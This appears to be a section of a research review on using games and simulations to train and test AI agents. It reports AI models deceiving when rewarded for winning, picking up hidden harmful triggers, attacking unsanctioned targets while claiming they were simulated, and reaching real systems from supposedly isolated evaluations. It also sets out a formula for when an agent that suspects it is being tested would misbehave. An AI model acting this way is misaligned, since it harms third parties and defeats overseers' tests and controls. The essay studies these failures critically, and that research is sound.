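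El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, but only on the kind of task each model had been trained for. They found that rewarding a model for winning can make it less honest at that task, but they did not test whether the dishonesty spreads to other tasks.

Competition can also make a model safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker to provoke harmful answers and a defender to avoid giving them. Training the two together made the defender more robust on new safety tests than training it against a fixed set of attacks did. The contest rewarded the defender for being safe, whereas El and Zou's models earned rewards for being popular.

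Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models with simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful or flattering answers, and measured how far each model learned to exploit those users. Larger models did this less in a therapy setting (the correlation with size was −0.84) but more when giving general advice (+0.81). Scores on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that measures unethical choices, had no reliable relationship with exploitation in any of the three settings. A model's behavior in a story may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will respond to rewards from people.

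### Why permission matters

A sentence in the prompt can change what a model learns, even when the actions and rewards stay the same. When Betley and others trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for a class, the models did not become broadly harmful. The researchers suggested that an assistant that secretly writes insecure code is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would do many other bad things, while one that writes it for a security teacher is just being helpful.

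*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, gives preliminary evidence that training on descriptions of a behaviour can also affect how a model behaves. Training a model on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could increase or decrease how often the model hacked.

Developers now use this idea deliberately, under the name inoculation prompting. They add an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. The removal is important, because permission can encourage the behaviour while it is in force. In the resource game studied in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced their plans and then acted differently 44% of the time. When the prompt allowed lying, this rose to 65%. (Some of these may have been changes of mind.)

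A game's rules might work like an inoculation prompt. If a model learns to bluff in a game that everyone knows includes bluffing, its behaviour is easy to explain without assuming it is dishonest in general. This is the best argument that habits learned in games stay there, though it is inferred from experiments on other tasks.

Permission may also hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the insecure code that had been requested for a class. Almost none of the models' answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but 7.1% were harmful when the researchers added a note that the answer was for teaching materials. With the same note, models trained on secure code still gave almost no harmful answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that prompts similar to the original instruction can easily bring the behaviour back.

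A cue only loosely related to the training data can trigger harmful behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained fish, and all the fish recipes also contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry, even though the question had nothing to do with cooking.

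Another of their experiments is closer to a game because it involved role-play. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies. An instruction to be funny when role-playing raised this to 90% in some copies. Even when told never to adopt unexpected characters, the models called themselves Hitler at a substantial rate.

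By analogy, a model that learned to deceive in Werewolf might do well on standard safety tests but deceive a customer when its instructions mention roles, rivals or winning. The effect may be milder in games, because RL trains a model on its own play, while the models in these experiments learned by imitation, often of text written by other models. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers from its own output instead of another model's, it gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction, down from 21.6%, and none under similar instructions. This did not help every model tested.

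### The missing experiment

A good experiment would start with identical copies of a large model and give each a different kind of training.

| Training for each copy | What a comparison with the first copy would test |
|---|---|
| Hidden-role games that reward deception | |
| Cooperative games with as much discussion and voting | Whether deception matters, or just playing games |
| The same deceptive conversations, described as real business | Whether knowing it's a game limits the spread |
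| The same games, with lying forbidden but still rewarded | Whether permission limits the spread |
| Maths problems, for the same amount of RL | Whether any long RL training has the same effect |

The copy trained on maths is needed because training a model to reason may change how it treats others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models often failed to keep cooperating in games where players contribute to a shared fund, while ordinary language models managed to.

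The researchers would also have to make sure that the copies differ only in the intended way. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), each control model trains with the same settings and random seed as the model it is compared with, and only the responses it learns from differ. The paper also flags a drop of more than five percentage points in a model's general ability as a possible problem, because a confused model can look like a dishonest one. With RL, the copies would write their own responses, so the researchers would have to match the number of games, the length of the conversations and, if possible, how often each copy wins.

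They should then test every copy on real kinds of work, with and without features that resemble a game. *DecepEval* (2026) is a possible starting point. It covers 28 professional scenarios, each in a neutral version and in versions that give the model a reason to deceive. Some of the nine models tested rarely deceived in the neutral versions but did so much more often when given a reason, enough to reverse their ranking.

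The test would need to be large enough to detect even a small increase in lying, which would matter in a model that talks to millions of people. If training raised the share of deceptive answers from 1% to 2%, researchers would see about six deceptive answers in 290 conversations instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 2,300 conversations with each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They should also train each copy several times, because Dubiński and colleagues' role-play results varied greatly between runs.

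A separate version of the experiment could use violent games. Players in Werewolf kill each other only by naming a victim, so He and colleagues' results can't show whether a model that has spent years shooting people in a realistic game would be more willing to harm someone with a robot.

### Mistaking a real situation for a game

Even a model that has learned to deceive or attack only in games could do so elsewhere if it mistakes a real task for a game. Its training may give it little practice at telling them apart. If all its training tasks are simulated, it never loses reward by assuming that a task is simulated. More realistic simulations make the problem worse, because they remove the differences that the model could use to recognise a real task.

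The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) that Astra often reasoned about whether parts of a test were simulated, and correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. It sometimes justified attacking targets it had no permission to attack by saying they were simulated. The targets were simulated, so the attacks did no harm. But a model that acts on such guesses will sometimes be wrong, as happened in security tests where agents reached real systems. AISI says it is still an open question how much the belief affects behaviour.

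But a mistaken belief can't explain everything. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a security incident at AISI in July 2026 involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The investigators used a simulation without internet access and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. As they made more edits, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often.

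The model may have known that the target was real and attacked anyway, or it may have considered whether it was real only when someone asked. Either way, giving it the information wasn't enough to change what it did. In a simulation, Hacker-Opus also attacked a third party's systems after describing them as real without being asked.

These failures need different remedies. A model that mistakes reality for a game needs clearer information about whether it is in one, or a habit of treating doubtful cases as real. That habit would have little downside, since a model that wrongly treats a game as real might only lose the game. But a model that attacks people it has identified as real needs different training, because its attacks don't result from mistaking reality for a game. Developers also can't rely on telling a model when it's in a game, because anyone who wanted help with a real attack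 could tell it the same thing.

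## Is a virtual world a safe place to train and study AI?

An agent can safely make mistakes in a virtual world as long as nothing it does there can affect anything outside. But its behavior there may not show how it would act elsewhere, because most capable models know what a game is and may behave differently in one.

### Harmless mistakes and complete records

An agent that floods a village in Minecraft harms no real people, and researchers can stop the run at any moment or reload the world and try again. They can't undo an email that an agent has sent to a customer.

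Faldor and colleagues had all these protections when their four agents killed the Ender Dragon. The server saved the world every five minutes and logged every program, chat message and death. The researchers could watch the run on a live dashboard and pause it, though they never had to.

But a complete record helps only if someone reads it. The agents generated about 16 million tokens before the win, a quarter of them private reasoning. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 800 hours to read them all. This is presumably why the researchers themselves checked only a sample of the logs and had a fifth agent, the Observer, follow the run.

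Researchers can also repeat a run, which helps with failures that happen only occasionally. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction q of its runs, then

chance of n clean runs in a row = (1 − q)ⁿ

One clean run is little reassurance, because an agent that misbehaves in half its runs still has a 50% chance of behaving well in the first. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs, researchers would need about 300 clean runs, which would cost about $156,000 at $520 each. Shorter tests are cheaper, but they can miss failures that appear only after hours of play.

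### Agents that have never heard of a computer

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) proposes that researchers compare AI designs by raising small societies of agents in closed simulations, which he calls simboxes. Agents would count as altruistic if they helped other agents get what those agents wanted. Only designs that produced agents both intelligent and altruistic would go on to train in the real world. Cannell thinks the extra compute could be as little as one additional training run, because simulating a world takes little compute compared with running the minds inside it.

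The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced would be detailed fantasy worlds with magic in place of technology. Magic would give the agents a difficult puzzle worth solving, and some spells could stand in for inventions like nuclear weapons.

Researchers would measure altruism by putting an agent in situations where it could gain at others' expense. Human judges would score its choices and could also inspect its thoughts. In the hardest test, one agent gains enough power to rule its world. It can then either give up its own life to bring all the others back, or keep its power for ever while they stay dead. Researchers could also copy the losers out of several such worlds and ask which winner's world they would rather live in.

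The agents would not know they were being tested. They would have no concept of a computer or a simulation, and Cannell argues that even a brilliant mind couldn't escape without that knowledge. A genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might become a philosopher like Plato, but couldn't become a hacker without knowing what a computer is.

Cannell worries more about religion. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so the designers could learn little about its values from its kindness. They would therefore have to write belief systems without divine judgement, or with judgement based on rules unrelated to altruism. Cannell admits that human societies have tended towards the beliefs he wants to avoid, although he finds Confucianism encouraging.

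Hiding the scores would prevent an agent from learning to please the judges during its life. But the researchers would still choose designs by those scores, and over many rounds this would favour whatever impresses the judges, which may not be altruism. The size of the world also matters, because a simulated village might show whether an agent is cruel to its neighbours but not how it would treat a rival nation.

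The proposal is also in tension with Cannell's claim that what an AI becomes depends most on the environment that supplies its training data. If that claim is right, a design that produced altruists in a fantasy kingdom might produce something else when trained on the internet, and the test would not have shown this.

The biggest practical difficulty is that developers no longer build capable agents this way. The agents that got furthest in Minecraft started from language models already trained on text about Minecraft, computers and AI safety. Cannell accepts that a moderately superhuman AI trained on much of the internet could be hard to contain. He adds that its awareness of being in a simulation could spoil the test, and he advises against trying.

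Researchers could instead train an agent from scratch, but agents without language have learned slowly even in simple games such as Craftax. They could also train a language model only on text that never mentions modern technology. There may not be enough of that text, though, and if another language model wrote more, it could include hints of the modern world. The simbox is an interesting proposal, but nobody yet knows how to build the kind of AI it is meant for.

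### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects a test is in much the same position as a villager who expects divine judgement. Suppose a selfish agent would gain g by misbehaving in the real world, but would lose c by misbehaving in a test, because its developers would retrain it. If it thinks the probability of a test is p, misbehaving pays on average when

(1 − p) × g > p × c, or equivalently p < g ÷ (g + c)

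With g = 1 and c = 4, the agent misbehaves whenever it thinks the chance that it is being tested is below 20%. If it puts that chance at 60% in a game and 5% in an office, it will behave perfectly in every game and badly in the office. If it puts the chance at 5% in both places, it will misbehave in both, and the game will give a useful warning. A test can therefore be useful even if the agent doubts that it is real, as long as it looks as real as the work the agent will do later.

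Minecraft looks nothing like an office, so if a model can recognise the game, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave in an office. Actual models may not adjust their behaviour to how real a setting seems, though. Mythos 5, for example, attacked just as often when its target seemed more real.

Researchers can learn more from an agent's bad behaviour in a game than from its good behaviour, provided the bad behaviour isn't part of the game. An agent that ignores a clear limit set by its user has a fault that could matter elsewhere. Games are therefore more useful for finding some faults than for showing that an agent has none.

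### Tasks that only people can judge

Some safety research in games doesn't depend on what the agent believes. The BASALT contest addressed a common cause of reward failures, which is that people often can't write down exactly what they want. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) proposed four Minecraft tasks described in simple English, with no programmed reward. People who had read the same descriptions would judge the results.

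In 2022 the tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village and build a village house. Writing code to recognise a good house would be much harder than writing code to count its blocks. Without a programmed reward, an agent can't exploit a scoring bug as the boat did in CoastRunners, but it could still learn to build things that only look good on video.

The first contest didn't identify a best method. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams took very different approaches, performed about equally well overall and did well on different tasks. The contest also attracted fewer entrants than its sister competition, in which agents had to find diamonds.

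*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the second contest, which 63 teams entered. The organisers gave them more than 600 hours of recorded human play and OpenAI's VPT model, which could already move around Minecraft. Judges compared videos of two agents at a time and chose the agent that had done the task better. A rating system turned their choices into scores.

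| Player | Average score over the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, in second place | 0.13 |
| The organisers' imitation agent | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp won by doing much of the specification by hand. Every task involved walking around, finding a target and doing something there, so the team used VPT for the walking, trained image-recognition networks to spot things like animals and places for a fence, and wrote scripts for much of the rest. This was a sensible way to win, but it requires people to work out a procedure for each new task.

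KAIROS tried something closer to the purpose of the contest. People compared pairs of videos of its agent, and a network learned to predict their choices by giving each video a total reward, R:

probability that people prefer video A to video B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

If the network gives A a total reward of 2 and B a total reward of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices, and the agent then learns from both the rewards and the recordings. KABasalt also aimed to learn from preferences. Both teams finished slightly below the organisers' agent, which learned only by imitation.

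Learning from preferences may still be a good idea despite this result. The rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of retraining for all four tasks, and KABasalt's members had to spend much of their effort making incompatible software work together. But the contest produced a good set of problems and not much of a solution. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that teams can usually do well on a leaderboard without following the organizers' intent, so they gave separate prizes for research. KAIROS and KABasalt each won one.

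Human judgement was also less clear-cut than a programmed score. In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons a draw. The figure fell to between 27% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task, but the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges, so better agents may not be the only reason. A later dataset, *BEDD* (2023), helps others continue this work by providing recordings from experienced players who all used the same version of Minecraft.

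### A game made for testing AI

Encultured AI, a company co-founded by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, planned to build a game for this kind of research. *Announcing Encultured AI*, from August 2022, proposed an online world where many people would play for fun and AI developers could send in their systems. If an AI ruined the game by wrecking players' property, or more subtly by changing their culture in ways they disliked, that would be a reason not to let it act alone in the real world.

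This plan is attractive because real people would react to the AI in ways nobody had scripted. The company needed players to enjoy themselves, so it also hoped its interests would align with its safety goals. It promised to avoid creating game characters that could suffer.

Readers objected that an AI that realised it was in a game might behave differently outside it. One added that a human-level AI would certainly realise this if random members of the public talked to it, and that it could manipulate some of them. Using only a few expert players would reduce both risks but produce much less data. Another reader thought the founders had underestimated how hard games are to make, and gave an 80% chance that they would give up within a year.

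Encultured eventually abandoned the plan and moved into healthcare, where it now operates as HealthcareAgents. It doesn't seem to have published any safety results from the game, so its change of direction is better evidence of how difficult the business was than of whether the test would have worked.

### The diamond maximiser

Researchers can run small tests in existing games much more easily. *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations* describes one that Michael Andrzejewski built in Minecraft for a hackathon. He told a language-model agent to fill an area 100 blocks long, 100 wide and 320 high with diamonds, without affecting anything outside it. The agent could use Minecraft's administrator commands, which create blocks and objects instantly.

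At first the agent used various commands to create more diamonds. Some affected things outside the permitted area, and the agent crashed the game. Andrzejewski then told it to use only the command that fills a box with one kind of block. A single command can fill at most 32,768 blocks, so the agent needed about a hundred commands to finish.

In several trials, the agent began to stray from its goal around the fourteenth action, placing diamond ore instead of solid diamond blocks. By action 22 it was placing gold ore, and it later seemed to be building a castle out of gold, glass and other materials. The original instruction stayed in its prompt throughout, but the agent could see only its last ten actions. Andrzejewski suspects that one unusual choice made the next more likely, because the agent took its own recent actions as a guide.

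Andrzejewski then added a second model with no memory of the run, which periodically checked the agent's actions and reminded it of the goal. All five later attempts succeeded, compared with none of the five early ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. However, he also changed the instructions along the way, so the checker may not account for all of the improvement. His account is also inconsistent, as he reports that the checker completely eliminated the drift but struggled to recognise subtle drift.

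Even so, the test is a good example of how games can help safety research. Without harming anyone, it revealed that the agent overstepped a boundary and drifted from its goal, faults that would matter in an agent managing hospital records. The agent also acted too fast for people to step in, which is useful to learn before deployment. But the test doesn't show how often either fault would occur in a hospital, and a checker that works for gold ore might miss a bad treatment plan.

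### The game is not the barrier

A game world limits an agent only if the computers and tools the agent uses limit it too. A modern coding agent may play from a computer with internet access. In 2026, agents in supposedly isolated evaluations reached real systems, according to reports by Anthropic in July and by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in August.

In the dragon run, each agent's in-game programs could control only its own character and couldn't write files or start other processes. But the agents themselves ran on cloud machines with a shell (a tool for giving commands directly to the computer), file editing and web search. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the programs their agents ran in the game made a network request, and they found no safety incidents. That is reassuring about this run, but Minecraft couldn't have stopped an agent from misusing the tools it had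 outside the game.

A safer design would give the agent only the tools the test requires and enforce those limits outside the agent's control. Researchers would also have to record what the agent does with the shell as carefully as what it does in the game. Cannell suggests also restricting what leaves the simulation, perhaps to only a score for the riskiest agents. This would limit the damage a bad agent could do, but researchers would learn less about why it got that score.

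### Worlds designed to surprise

Isolation becomes more important when training is open-ended, because the process is meant to keep producing things that observers can't predict. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe a tension between creativity and control. Researchers could check every agent and task in advance if they could list them all, but then the process would no longer be open-ended. If they block everything unfamiliar, they may lose the odd intermediate steps that lead to useful discoveries, as they did in the maze experiments with novelty search.

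Even a very good safety check can fail if the process runs long enough. Suppose one product in a thousand is harmful and gets past the check. The chance that at least one harmful product has got through is 63% after 1,000 products and over 99% after 5,000. Later products may build on earlier ones, so a harmful trick can spread before anyone notices. When a language model writes the environments as code, as in OMNI-EPIC, a mistake can also affect the computer that runs them.

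Ecoffet and his colleagues suggest studying the problem in artificial life, a field that has long used simulated evolution. Researchers there could measure how much control people can add before a system stops producing new things. This is practical because the simulated creatures are usually simple and easy to contain. It is uncertain whether the lessons would apply to agents built on large language models.

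In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue that open-ended AI systems are hard to predict and control, and that their goals may shift as they change. They recommend oversight that continues and adapts as the system changes, because approval at the start can't cover what it will produce later. They also call for people other than the developers to take part. But people can't check more just because the system produces more, and if another AI does most of the checking, its mistakes will affect the oversight too.

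### Does a safe training ground speed up dangerous agents?

Even a perfectly isolated world could make AI more dangerous if it helped developers build capable, autonomous agents sooner. Cheap practice without consequences helps anyone trying to build such an agent, whatever they plan to do with it. Faldor and colleagues point out that complex software engineering requires the same long-term planning and teamwork that their agents needed to kill the dragon.

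The standard reply to concerns about training AI in games is that people should study teams of agents where every step is visible before trusting them with real tasks. Developers are already selling agents that write software and use computers. Avoiding games would do little to stop this, and some failures that could have happened in Minecraft would happen at work instead.

The strength of the objection depends on the research. Andrzejewski tested existing models and did not train any, so his experiment probably sped up AI very little. BASALT is harder to defend because it released training data and encouraged better ways to train agents. Learning from human preferences has made chatbots better behaved but also much more useful, and a method that worked in Minecraft could do the same for agents. Open-ended training is the most worrying because it is usually meant to increase capability, and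 what it produces is the hardest to check.

The reply also depends on someone acting on the test results. If an agent repeatedly leaves its permitted area in Minecraft and its developer releases it unchanged, the test has protected nobody. Encultured rightly planned to treat failure in the game as a reason not to deploy an AI. Developers could adopt that rule without building a new game, by deciding before a test which results would delay a release.
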